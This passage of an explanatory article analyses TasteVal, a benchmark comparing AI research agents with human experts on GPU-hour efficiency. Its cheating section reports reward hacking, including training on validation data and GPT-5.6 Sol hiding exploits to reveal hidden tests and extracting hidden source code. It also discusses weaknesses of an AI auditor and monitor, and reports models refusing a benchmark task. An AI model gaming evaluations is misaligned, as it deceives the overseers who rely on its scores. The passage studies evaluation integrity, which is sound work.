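The same penalty causes problems when two runs finish with nearly equal scores. Suppose both curves flatten at hour 20. If the model finishes slightly above the expert, the calculation counts 40 hours for the expert and 20 for the model. If the model finishes slightly below, it counts 20 hours for the expert and 40 for the model.

| Case | Expert's GPU hours | Model's GPU hours | Compute multiplier |
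|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes the expert's final score at hour 20 and ends far above it | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Model ends at a score the expert reached at hour 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Both flatten at hour 20, model ends just above | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Both flatten at hour 20, model ends just below | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |

A negligible difference in score has changed the multiplier fourfold, even though the two curves look tied. A model that wins narrowly also gets the same multiplier of 2 as one that wins easily.

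The size of the jump depends on when progress stops. If both curves flatten at hour *h*, the two possible results are 40/*h* and *h*/40. At hour 35 they are 1.14 and 0.88, a small jump, but at hour 10 they are 4 and 0.25. If both curves rise steadily to the end of the budget, there is no jump.

Scores in real runs often flatten. After hour 30, the test score of the selected submission improved in only 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1 and 21% of runs by OpenAI's older GPT-5. Near ties between models of similar strength are also likely to be common.

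If chance decides who finishes slightly ahead, the errors tend to cancel over many runs, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. But a model that scored slightly higher than the expert in every run of such a task would get a multiplier of 2, and readers couldn't tell from the multiplier alone how close the scores had been.

### Averaging the runs

Each model has six runs per task. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers from these runs using a *geometric mean*, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. They take it first over the runs within each task and then over the resulting task figures, so every task counts equally.

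For example, suppose a model makes three runs at each of two tasks, with multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 on the first and 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the second. The products are 8 for the first task and 0.125 for the second, and their cube roots are 2 and 0.5. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, so the model is level with the expert overall. This seems right, because the model is ahead by a factor of two on one task and behind by the same factor on the other.

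The geometric mean gives consistent results whether the model is compared with the expert or the expert with the model, because inverting all the ratios inverts their geometric mean. An ordinary average doesn't have this property. The average of the same six ratios is 1.46, and the average of their inverses is also 1.46, so the model and the expert would each be 46% more efficient than the other, which is impossible.

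The geometric mean also limits the influence of a single extreme task, but only partly. If a model tied with the expert on six tasks and had a multiplier of 100 on a seventh, its ordinary average would be 15.1 and its geometric mean 1.93. Someone who saw only the 1.93 might think the model was nearly twice as efficient as the expert on every task. Multipliers on individual TasteVal tasks often do differ by orders of magnitude.

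### Measuring Opus 5.5 against Opus 5.0

So far the model's opponent has been the expert baseline. That comparison works well only for models near the human level.

The multiplier doesn't distinguish between weak models whose runs end below the score of the expert's first submission. If that submission came after one GPU hour, all of those runs get 1/40. For strong models, the multiplier doesn't reflect anything that happens after they pass the expert's best score. Two models that both pass it at hour 10 each get a multiplier of 4, even if one then stalls and the other doubles its score.

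Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three reference points: GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023), the human experts, and Claude Opus 5.0 (the direct predecessor of Opus 5.5). They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, using the same rule as before. The experts have no release date, so Jaffe and Sherburn assign them that of Opus 4.8. They measure an old model such as GPT-4o in units of GPT-4, and Opus 5.5 in units of Opus 5.0. Finally, they convert the result into human units.

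For the conversion, Jaffe and Sherburn estimate how much more efficient Opus 5.0 is than the experts. They do this using bridging models, which are close enough in ability to both Opus 5.0 and the experts for both comparisons to be informative. A model qualifies if its overall multiplier is between 0.05 and 3.0 in each comparison.

This example uses invented numbers for one task. One bridging model has a multiplier of 1.2 against the experts and 0.6 against Opus 5.0, which suggests that Opus 5.0 is 1.2/0.6 = 2 times as efficient as the experts. Another bridging model has multipliers of 0.9 and 0.6, which suggests that Opus 5.0 is 1.5 times as efficient. The geometric mean of 2 and 1.5 is 1.73. If Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.3 against Opus 5.0, its multiplier in human units would be 1.3 × 1.73, or about 2.25.

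The published figure of 2.3 therefore depends partly on how other models performed against the experts and against Opus 5.0, so it doesn't directly measure how soon Opus 5.5 passed the best expert. If the conversion ratio were 20% too high on every task, the figures for Opus 5.5 and every other model measured against Opus 5.0 would also be 20% too high.

The ratio varies up to ninefold between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it separately for each one. Within a task, they assume it is the same at every score, although Opus 5.0 might well reach a mediocre result only slightly faster than the experts and an excellent one much faster. The published interval includes some of the uncertainty in the ratios, because each bootstrap draw re-estimates them, but not all of it, because every draw uses the same set of bridging models.

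A reference is also stricter than a typical run. It combines several runs, and at each score it counts the fewest GPU hours that any of them needed, so it may use the fast start of one run and the strong finish of another. An average Opus 5.5 run is therefore compared with the best parts of several Opus 5.0 runs, which lowers its result. The conversion should mostly cancel this effect, because the bridging models were measured against the same reference and their results were lower too. Nothing offsets the strictness of the human reference.

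The method is complex, but it produces a scale with no fixed top. When models become too strong for Opus 5.0 to be a useful opponent, Jaffe and Sherburn can add a newer reference model to the chain without changing older models' scores or finding better human experts.

### The performance multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn also report a *performance multiplier*, which compares final scores and ignores how soon a run reached them. The score of a single run is

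*s* = (*y* − *y*<sub>naive</sub>) / (*y*<sub>expert</sub> − *y*<sub>naive</sub>)

where *y* is the test score of the run's official submission, *y*<sub>naive</sub> is the score of the naive baseline and *y*<sub>expert</sub> is the score of the best human attempt. In the nine-language example, suppose the naive solution has a loss of 6.0, the expert gets it down to 4.0 and the model to 3.8. Then *s* = (3.8 − 6.0) / (4.0 − 6.0) = 1.1. The model has improved on the naive solution by 10% more than the expert did. The formula works whether high or low scores are better, because the signs cancel.

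Jaffe and Sherburn take the ordinary average of a model's runs within each task, counting any run below the naive baseline as 0. They then combine the task averages, again using the geometric mean. For example, if a model's three runs at one task score 1.2, 0.9 and −0.4, the last becomes 0 and the average is 0.7. If its average on a second task is 1.4, its performance multiplier is the square root of 0.7 × 1.4, or 0.99.

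A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so a task on which no run beats the naive baseline counts as 0.01 instead. This is still a heavy penalty. A model that scored 1.2 on seven tasks and 0.01 on the eighth would have a geometric mean of 0.66. The penalty doesn't apply to the task Opus 5.5 refused, because Jaffe and Sherburn treat a refusal as missing data.

The expert baseline has a compute multiplier and a performance multiplier of 1. A performance multiplier of 2 would mean twice the expert's improvement over a weak solution. That could be far harder to achieve than a compute multiplier of 2, or even impossible if the expert was already more than halfway from the weak solution to the best score the data allow.

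### How a small lead becomes a large saving

Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier of 2.3 but a performance multiplier of only 1.14. The compute multiplier can be much larger because progress usually slows down during a run. Early experiments produce the big improvements, and later ones take more and more GPU hours for each small gain. Even a slight lead in score can therefore correspond to many GPU hours.

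Suppose, for example, that every doubling of GPU hours adds 0.12 to the normalised score. The expert reaches 1 at hour 40, so the expert's score after *h* hours is 1 + 0.12 × log<sub>2</sub>(*h*/40). If the model's curve is 0.14 higher throughout, it reaches 1 when 0.12 × log<sub>2</sub>(*h*/40) = −0.14, which is at about 18 hours. The model's final score is only 14% higher than the expert's, but it matched the expert in less than half the GPU time, so its multiplier is about 2.2.

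The 0.12 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With the same lead of 0.14, the multiplier is 2 raised to the power of 0.14 divided by the gain per doubling:

| Score gained per doubling of GPU hours | Hours the model needs to match the expert | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 0.12 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.30 | 28.9 | 1.4 |

When the curves are flatter, a given lead is worth more hours, and noise has a larger effect on the multiplier. If luck raised a model's curve by 0.03, its multiplier would rise by about 19% when a doubling adds 0.12, and by about 52% when it adds 0.05. Compute multipliers are therefore likely to be noisier than scores, especially on tasks where everyone progresses slowly.

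The saving is still real, because the last few percentage points are expensive. For example, METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) reports that in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

In the illustration, the model is ahead by the same factor at every score, because raising this kind of curve by a fixed amount is equivalent to speeding it up by a fixed factor. A single multiplier therefore fully describes how the two Researchers compare. But METR warns that newer models may gain disproportionately at high levels of spending. In that case the multiplier would depend on the length of the run, and a figure from a 40-hour budget wouldn't hold for a 400-hour one.

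Jaffe and Sherburn could compare the 40-hour budget only with shorter ones. They cut off every run early and repeated the whole calculation. For cut-offs of 10 hours or more, the multiplier of Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4, and the models' ranking hardly changed. The 40-hour budget therefore doesn't seem to favor Opus 5.5 compared with a shorter one.

### One experiment at a time

TasteVal measures serial compute. Each run has a single chip, and the Researcher works on one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean the model could finish in the same time with half as many chips.

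The difference comes from learning between experiments. Suppose each experiment takes one hour on one chip. With one chip for 40 hours, a Researcher can run 40 experiments in a row and use all the earlier results to plan each new one. With 40 chips for one hour, it can also run 40 experiments in 40 GPU hours, but it has to choose them all before seeing any results.

The second Researcher needs a somewhat different skill. It has only one round, so it can't correct a bad guess later and has to choose a varied set of experiments that will be informative together. Being excellent at reading a loss curve and adjusting the plan would be of little use. A Researcher's serial multiplier could therefore be higher or lower than its parallel one.

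AI companies work somewhere between these extremes. They run many experiments at once, in many rounds over weeks or months. They can also finish a large experiment sooner, up to a point, by spreading it over many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn think a multiplier for parallel computing would probably grow faster than the serial one as models improve, but TasteVal has no parallel version to test this.

### Why not a time horizon

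*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the best-known measure of progress in AI agents. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it can complete without help half of the time, where length is how long the task takes human professionals. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours.

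Jaffe and Sherburn wanted TasteVal to give forecasters a score in units of compute. They considered using a time horizon but rejected it because it is based on which tasks a model completes.

A time horizon also needs a definition of success for each task. Success is easy to define for a program that either passes its tests or doesn't, but the nine-language task has no loss at which it is complete. With a cutoff at a loss of 4.0, a model at 3.99 would pass, a model at 4.01 would fail, and a model at 3.5 would get no more credit than the one at 3.99.

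The last objection is that a time horizon would need more human data than TasteVal has. The scale is human working time, so people have to attempt tasks of many different lengths. TasteVal's eight tasks are too few to estimate a horizon, and they probably vary too little in length because they all have the same budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon at 99% reliability would need many more tasks, and very short ones, for which good human baselines are harder to get. The 24 human attempts in TasteVal had already cost about $219,000.

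Jaffe and Sherburn also rejected *item response theory*, a statistical method that schools and testing companies use to estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions together. It would have put every model on one scale without a chain of references. But the scale's units don't convert to GPU hours, and because the method estimates all the scores together, each new model's results would slightly change the scores of all the earlier ones.

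## By how much Opus 5.5 beat the experts, and how certain that is

Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier of 2.30, equivalent to using about 17 GPU hours where the expert used 40. The 95% interval runs from 35 hours to 9. Its performance multiplier is 1.14, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.31. With the invented losses from the nine-language example (6.0 for the naive solution and 4.0 for the best expert), a multiplier of 1.14 would mean a loss of 3.72. The ends of the interval would mean losses of 3.98, which is hardly better than the expert, and 3.38.

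The table compares Opus 5.5 with six of the other models Jaffe and Sherburn tested, including GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's strongest entry) and o1 (one of OpenAI's early reasoning models).

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 | 1.01–1.31 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 | 0.91–1.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 | 0.94–1.32 |
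| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 | 0.91–1.35 |
| Expert baseline | 1.00 | | 1.00 | |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 | 0.80–1.37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 | 0.22–0.73 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 | 0.06–0.48 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose intervals lie entirely above 1, though the same is true of a variant of Opus 5.0 with extra thinking time. The intervals for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.8 all include 1, so any of these models could be level with the experts. GPT-5 and o1 are clearly behind the experts. The expert baseline needed less than three GPU hours to match o1's result after 40.

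The top four models have nearly equal final scores, between 1.09 and 1.14. Their compute multipliers differ much more, as expected when progress slows late in a run.

### Telling the models apart

Jaffe and Sherburn found a statistically significant difference between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5.0 in a comparison on six of the tasks, even though the two models' intervals overlap a lot.

Both findings can be true because much of the chance variation affects all the models alike. For example, if the best expert on some task happens to be weak, every model looks good on that task. The ratio of two multipliers is therefore more certain than either multiplier, as it was for Opus 4.8 with and without a separate Coder.

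The interval for the Opus 4.8 ratio ran from about 0.66 to 1.59 times its central value. If ratios between different models are about as precise, the lead of Opus 5.5 looks like this:

| Opus 5.5 compared with | Ratio of compute multipliers | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.78 | 1.2–2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.44 | 0.9–2.3 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.34 | 0.9–2.1 |

By this estimate, Opus 5.5 is better than its predecessor, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could be due to chance. Anthropic also found little difference between two of its 2026 models, rating the AI research ability of Opus 5.5 as "at or slightly above" that of Claude Mythos 5.1.

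### Seven tasks and a few experts each

Most of the uncertainty about the average multiplier of 2.30 comes from the small number of tasks. Multipliers differ so much between tasks that the average depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes.

If Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.6 on six tasks and 20 on the seventh, the geometric mean would be 2.3. About one bootstrap draw in three would leave out the seventh task, and the mean would fall to 1.6. In a draw that included it twice, the mean would be 3.3. As this invented example shows, one unusual task can produce a wide interval even if every run went exactly as expected.

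The real spread can't be far from this. If nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, an interval from 1.15 to 4.37 implies that the multiplier on a typical task differs from the average by a factor of about 2.5. If the multipliers follow a bell curve of that width on a logarithmic scale, the experts would be ahead on about one task in five or six. So Opus 5.5 may well have lost to the best expert on one of its seven tasks.

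Jaffe and Sherburn write that Opus 5.5 "significantly outperforms" the expert baseline. That claim depends on the lower end of the interval staying above 1, and the bootstrap tends to produce intervals that are too narrow when it has only a handful of items to draw from. The standard correction for seven observations would widen this one by about a third on a logarithmic scale, to roughly 0.9 to 5.6, which includes 1, a tie. A smaller error makes the interval too wide, because redrawing runs as well as tasks counts some of the noise between runs twice. The correct lower end is probably close to 1, and it would be unwise to rely on its being above or below.

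More model runs would cost little but wouldn't help much, since variation between runs is the smaller source of uncertainty. Halving the width of the interval (again on a logarithmic scale) would take about four times as many tasks, or 28 instead of seven. An average of 2.30 would then have an interval of roughly 1.6 to 3.2. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took 30 hours to design and build, which is manageable. The main expense would be the experts, who would add about $570,000 for 21 more tasks, assuming three attempts per task at the average cost.

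The experts are also a small sample, and the interval doesn't account for which experts happened to be recruited, because every bootstrap draw uses the same expert curves.

In terms of the performance multiplier, Opus 5.5 would have had no lead in final score if the best expert on every task had improved on the naive solution by 14% more. Recruiting ten experts per task would raise the best expert's expected score by about 0.7 standard deviations. If one standard deviation among experts is 0.2 on the normalised scale, that gain is 0.14, which equals the whole lead. Two or three experts per task are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, but 0.2 isn't an unreasonable guess.

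A different group of experts could also have been weaker, which would have made Opus 5.5 look even better. Its lead over a typical expert is much more certain than its lead over the best of a few.

### The refused task

Jaffe and Sherburn tested Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on only seven tasks because both models refused to work on the eighth. They left out an earlier model, Fable 5.0, altogether because it refused so often on most of the tasks.

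They don't say which task Opus 5.5 refused or why. One of the benchmark's topics is making models resist adversarial prompts, and a request for experiments with such prompts could look like a request to write them, but this is only a guess. The refusal may instead have come from the model's safeguard filters. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 rarely refuses harmless requests, but also that the company has temporarily made the safeguards more cautious while it works to reduce the filters' false alarms.

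Because Jaffe and Sherburn treat the refusal as missing data, the headline figures compare Opus 5.5 on seven tasks with other models on eight. To check whether this matters, they scored every model and the expert baseline on the same seven. Opus 5.5's result was 2.25 (interval 1.16 to 4.29), and Fable 5.1's was 1.68. The result for Opus 5.5 changes slightly even though its own runs are the same, presumably because dropping a task affects which other models are used to convert its score into human units.

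This check shows that the extra task made little difference to the other models, but not how Opus 5.5 would have done on it. In a very bad case, with a multiplier of 1/40 on the eighth task, Opus 5.5 would average about 1.3. So the missing task alone couldn't have put the model behind the experts on average, although the interval would then certainly have included a tie. The performance multiplier would fall further, from 1.14 to 0.63, with a score of 0.01 on the eighth task.

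Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the score is for. Leaving refusals out makes sense in a measure of taste, because a refusal doesn't show how good the model's experiments would have been. But a company that needed the eighth task done would get nothing from Opus 5.5, while GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 both attempted it.

### Shorter budgets

When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the runs off at 10 hours or later, the multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for Opus 5.5 and between 1.6 and 2.0 for Fable 5.1. Even with a 5-hour cutoff, the order of the models had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the final order, where 1 means identical.

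The results at different cut-offs aren't independent, because they all come from the same runs. If the experts were unusually weak or the tasks unusually suited to Opus 5.5, every cut-off would be biased in the same way. The Researchers also knew they had 40 hours. An expert with only 10 might have skipped the exploratory experiments and worked on the score from the start, so a real 10-hour contest could have ended differently.

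The opposite worry is that the experts needed more time, since people often start slowly and catch up later. But when Jaffe and Sherburn pooled the curves from all the tasks, they found no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models with more GPU hours.

### The search for cheating

A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules, for example by training on the validation data, which every TasteVal task forbids. Training on the validation data was the most common violation and accounted for a third of all invalid submissions.

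After each run, an AI agent checked every submission for such violations. It had access to the task, all the transcripts and all the logs, and could take up to 100 turns. Jaffe and Sherburn then reviewed each flagged submission and discarded those that broke the rules. For some models, these included the official submission in up to 10% of runs. No official submissions were discarded for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.0 at its highest reasoning setting, or the human experts.

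The auditor was itself built on Opus 5.5, which weakens this check. If Opus 5.5 classified a shortcut as fair while working on a task, the auditor might do the same when reading the logs. The human review covered only the submissions that the auditor had flagged, so it could catch false alarms but not missed violations. Planting known violations in some of the logs would show how many the auditor misses, and a second auditor from another company would be less likely to miss the same ones.

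Opus 5.5 made 42 runs, six on each of seven tasks. Even a perfect auditor who found no violations in those runs couldn't rule out a true cheating rate of up to about 7%.

But a few missed violations would hardly change the result. If cheating had inflated one run's multiplier tenfold, the average over all 42 runs would be less than 6% too high. About 15 of the 42 runs would need to be inflated that much to explain the entire 2.30.

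Cheating has affected results much more in other tests. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

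In TasteVal, the auditor flagged the same model's official submission in only one of 48 runs (2%). A lenient auditor could explain the difference, but there are also good reasons to expect a low rate in TasteVal. To exploit a bug, a TasteVal Researcher would have to describe the exploit, get the description past the experiment monitor and have the Coder carry it out. Jaffe and Sherburn also wrote their prompts to discourage cheating, and METR believes that prompts can affect how often models cheat.

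### A Claude Coder for every Researcher

Using Claude for every supporting role could help Claude Researchers in two ways. The experiment monitor might accept descriptions more readily when their style resembles its own, and the Coder might interpret them more accurately. The final scores are less exposed to this bias because a fixed script calculates them.

The monitor shows little sign of bias. It rejected 2.4% of proposals from GPT-6 Astra and 2.2% of those from Opus 5.5. Among older models, it rejected 1.2% of proposals from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 4.0% of those from Claude Opus 4.7.

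It is harder to tell how well the Coder understood what it accepted. GPT-6 Astra's multiplier of 1.60 shows that a Researcher from another company can do very well with a Claude Coder. GPT-6 Astra ranks above Opus 5.0, which is from the Coder's own family, and its final scores are nearly equal to those of Opus 5.5. Weaker models don't show an advantage for the Coder's family either, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.12.

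The 1.60 is also relevant to the comparison with people. GPT-6 Astra's central estimate is well above the experts', although its interval includes a tie. If Opus 5.5 had beaten the experts only because it wrote like the Coder, GPT-6 Astra should have struggled as they did.

None of this shows what GPT-6 Astra would have scored with a Coder from OpenAI. A handicap of about 30% would explain why it finished behind Opus 5.5, since its 1.60 is 70% of Opus 5.5's 2.30. A much larger handicap is unlikely. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the multipliers with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Two straight lines, one for older models and one for newer ones, explain 95% of the variation, and a typical model is only about a third above or below them. If a Claude Coder doubled a Claude model's multiplier, the Claude and OpenAI models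 would probably form two visibly separate groups, but an advantage of 20% or 30% could easily go unnoticed.

A direct test would be fairly cheap because it needs no new experts. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could each repeat three of the tasks six times with a Coder from OpenAI. At the average cost of an Opus 5.5 run, the 36 runs would total about $10,000, slightly more than the cost of one human attempt.

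## How the models chose and read experiments

Using the same 40 GPU hours, the human experts proposed about twice as many experiments as Opus 5.5, so a typical human experiment was about half as large. The experts also abandoned more of their experiments partway through.

| Researcher | Experiments proposed per run | Cancelled per run | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | 49 | 5.38 | 11% |
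| Opus 5.5 | 24 | 1.55 | 7% |
| Opus 5.0 | 22 | 1.25 | 6% |
| Fable 5.1 | 24 | 0.62 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 0.14 | 1% |

GPT-4 proposed about 85 experiments per run and was among the weakest models, so proposing many experiments isn't in itself a sign of taste. The amount of work in each experiment also varied. Jaffe and Sherburn read transcripts of the runs and found that Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts typically tested one change at a time.

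Bundling experiments can waste GPU hours. Suppose a Researcher wants to try five learning rates at 0.4 GPU hours each. If it requests them one at a time, it can stop after two bad results and save 1.2 hours, or choose the other three differently. If it requests all five together, it can't adjust the later ones, and it has to watch the live curves to know when to cancel. Fable 5.1 rarely abandoned an idea midway, and when it did cancel an experiment, it was usually because of a bug.

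### Telling a gain from luck

Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this spread in their first experiment and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than the spread. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

Suppose the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. A useless change will then appear to improve the loss by at least 0.01 about 24% of the time. A Researcher who tries 20 useless changes, once each, can expect about five to appear to improve it by that much.

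*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), a note from METR, describes a real case in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent tune the training of a small language model for two days. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to reach a set level of ability by about 11%. Most were small adjustments to settings, but some only changed the random seed, which doesn't improve the method.

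Keeping a useless change often does little direct harm, because the score stays about the same. It does harm later if the Researcher spends more experiments building on it. So a model can have worse statistical habits than the experts and still finish ahead of them.

These observations come from reading selected transcripts, and those about seeds and bundling concern Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 cancelled experiments at more than twice Fable 5.1's rate and may be more careful in other ways too.

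For most of the models, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the test score of each run's official submission, which the model chose, with the best test score of any submission in that run. The gap was smallest for the weakest and strongest models and substantially larger for those in between. This is probably because a weak model's submissions are all about equally poor, so its choice hardly matters, while a middling model's submissions vary more in quality and it doesn't yet choose well among them.

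### Improving late in the run

Older models such as o1 often struggled to improve much on their first valid solution. They typically spent the rest of the budget on sweeps, trying one value after another for the same settings. Newer models more often found better uses for it. Fable 5.1 improved its score after hour 30 in twice as many runs as GPT-5 did.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found a similar contrast among seven models from the first half of 2026. On each of 36 tasks, the agents had 2 to 12 hours to improve a deliberately poor program. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first scored version already reached 84% of its eventual best score, and its later versions closed only 17% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Opus 4.7's first scored version reached 53% of its eventual best, and its later versions closed 53% of the remaining gap. Opus also had about 12 versions scored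 per run, compared with between two and three for Gemini.

Li and colleagues then tested how much the agents had learned from their own experiments. About halfway through a run, they gave the current program to a fresh copy of the agent, after deleting its memory, its notes and the comments in the code. They compared the next version this copy wrote with one written by an agent that remembered everything. On a scale from 0 to 1, memory raised the score by 0.145 for LongCat-2.0, one of the weaker models, but by only 0.036 for Opus 4.7, the strongest.

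Opus 4.7 therefore chose almost as good a next step when it had no record of what it had tried. It must have relied mostly on the current program and on what it knew before the run began. If Opus 5.5 works the same way, its lead over the experts may come more from broad knowledge of what usually works than from careful reading of results. That would fit the loose habits in the Fable 5.1 transcripts, but Li and colleagues didn't test any model as recent as Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1.

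### No inventions from models or experts

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how original the submissions were. They took 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, with equal numbers from each model's weaker, middling and stronger runs. Fable 5.0 searched the literature, with up to 100 turns per submission, and sorted them into four classes:

- A *tuned* submission follows an existing recipe or an obvious standard approach, perhaps with adjusted settings.
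- A *composed* submission combines published components in a way that nobody has published, but uses each one essentially as it was.
- A *modified* submission changes the structure of at least one borrowed component.
- An *invented* submission has at least one structural component that doesn't exist in the literature.

In the nine-language task, choosing better language shares and a better learning rate would presumably count as "tuned". Combining a published method for removing duplicate pages with a published quality filter would count as "composed".

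Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions among the 540 submissions. To check whether the models had original ideas that failed and so never became official submissions, they labelled about 1,600 more experiments from the top tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones, and again found no inventions.

Better runs used more elaborate ideas. Most submissions were tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5, while most were composed in runs above that level. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, and no earlier model had more than one in 30.

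The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, with none invented. The stronger model runs had a similar mix, so the experts were about as original as those models, and originality doesn't explain why Opus 5.5 beat them.

These results don't show that people and models are equally inventive in general. There were only 24 experts, so 8% is about two submissions. Even if one expert in ten would invent something under these conditions, a group of 24 would produce no inventions about 8% of the time. The conditions also discouraged invention, because anyone with 40 GPU hours and a score to improve is better off starting with methods that already work.

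Fable 5.0 never used the fourth label, so the results can't show whether it would recognise an invention. With web access and 100 turns, it could probably find some precedent for almost anything. One test would be to give it famous past inventions and hide everything published after each one.

Li and colleagues used a different standard and did find a few novel solutions. They took each model's best of three attempts at each task, 252 solutions in all, and had Opus 4.8 classify them. After checking the candidates by hand, they accepted three (1.2%) as novel. Another 44% of the solutions added several known techniques to a standard approach, and 6.3% exploited a loophole in the scoring.

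The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0. None of these models had the highest average score. Kimi's task, for example, was to predict the next frame of a video, and it recast the problem as estimating how each part of the picture was moving. All three solutions used familiar components in an unexpected way, so they might well have counted as composed or modified under Jaffe and Sherburn's definitions.

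Models also tend to stick to known problems when they are free to choose. According to *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), only 10.5% of AI-generated research ideas contained a research question absent from the papers the models started with. Most differences from earlier work were changes to methods or new combinations of methods.

### Low apples and high apples

An old idea can still be hard to think of, for instance when it comes from a distant field. METR (2026) therefore rated depth separately from origin when it classified the 77 records set in the NanoGPT speedrun up to March 2026.

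A *shallow* change is something like upgrading a software library or halving one setting. A *moderate* change adapts a known technique in a way that takes expertise, such as increasing the batch size in three phases during training. A *deep* change is a novel idea or a non-obvious borrowing from another field. The highest level, a *breakthrough*, is new research that others widely adopt. The speedrun's example is Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters. Developers later used Muon in large models such as Kimi K2.

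Shallow and moderate changes can make training much faster. Training became 31 times faster over the whole contest, and METR attributes a factor of about 21 to shallow and moderate changes, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper changes.

Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person, and METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. That is weak evidence of a limit on AI, because recent human records look much the same. One of the systems also found that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months.

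The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes METR's later study of AI agents on the speedrun. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but he considered most of them mere parameter tweaks.

Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model describes what happens if AI agents can make only the shallower improvements. Each possible improvement is an apple on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while a robot is cheaper and faster but can reach only a share *λ*, the ones at the bottom. The share of apples left on the tree is

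*λe*<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub></sup> + (1 − *λ*)*e*<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub></sup>

where *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>A</sub> are the amounts spent on the human and the agent, and *r*<sub>H</sub> and *r*<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which they find apples. The left-hand term is the low apples, which both can pick. The other term is the high ones, and the agent's spending doesn't appear in it.

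In this invented example, the agent can reach 60% of the apples and finds them four times as fast per dollar as a person does (*r*<sub>H</sub> = 1 and *r*<sub>A</sub> = 4):

| Amount spent | Apples left by the agent alone | Apples left by the human alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 61% |
| 1 | 41% | 37% |
| 2 | 40% | 14% |

The agent is well ahead at first, then runs out of apples it can reach. A second agent of the same kind adds almost nothing, because it can reach only the same ones. A more capable agent reaches higher, so it makes a burst of progress before it also stalls. This simple model leaves out that agents can also help people reach the high apples.

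Jaffe and Sherburn believe that progress on TasteVal has come mainly from shallow and moderate optimisation. The strongest submissions used no novel ideas and borrowed nothing surprising from other fields. Opus 5.5's lead is still real, but in the apple-picking model an agent can beat a person on a short budget even when much of the tree is out of its reach. No expert overtook Opus 5.5 within 40 GPU hours. Either Opus 5.5 could reach high enough for these tasks, or the budget ended while there were still low apples to pick.

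### Predicting a result before paying for it

A researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. To measure how well models could predict results, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments, some proposed by models and some by experts, from 120 runs on four of the tasks. They gave each model the task, a description of one experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same run with their scores, then asked it to predict the experiment's validation score.

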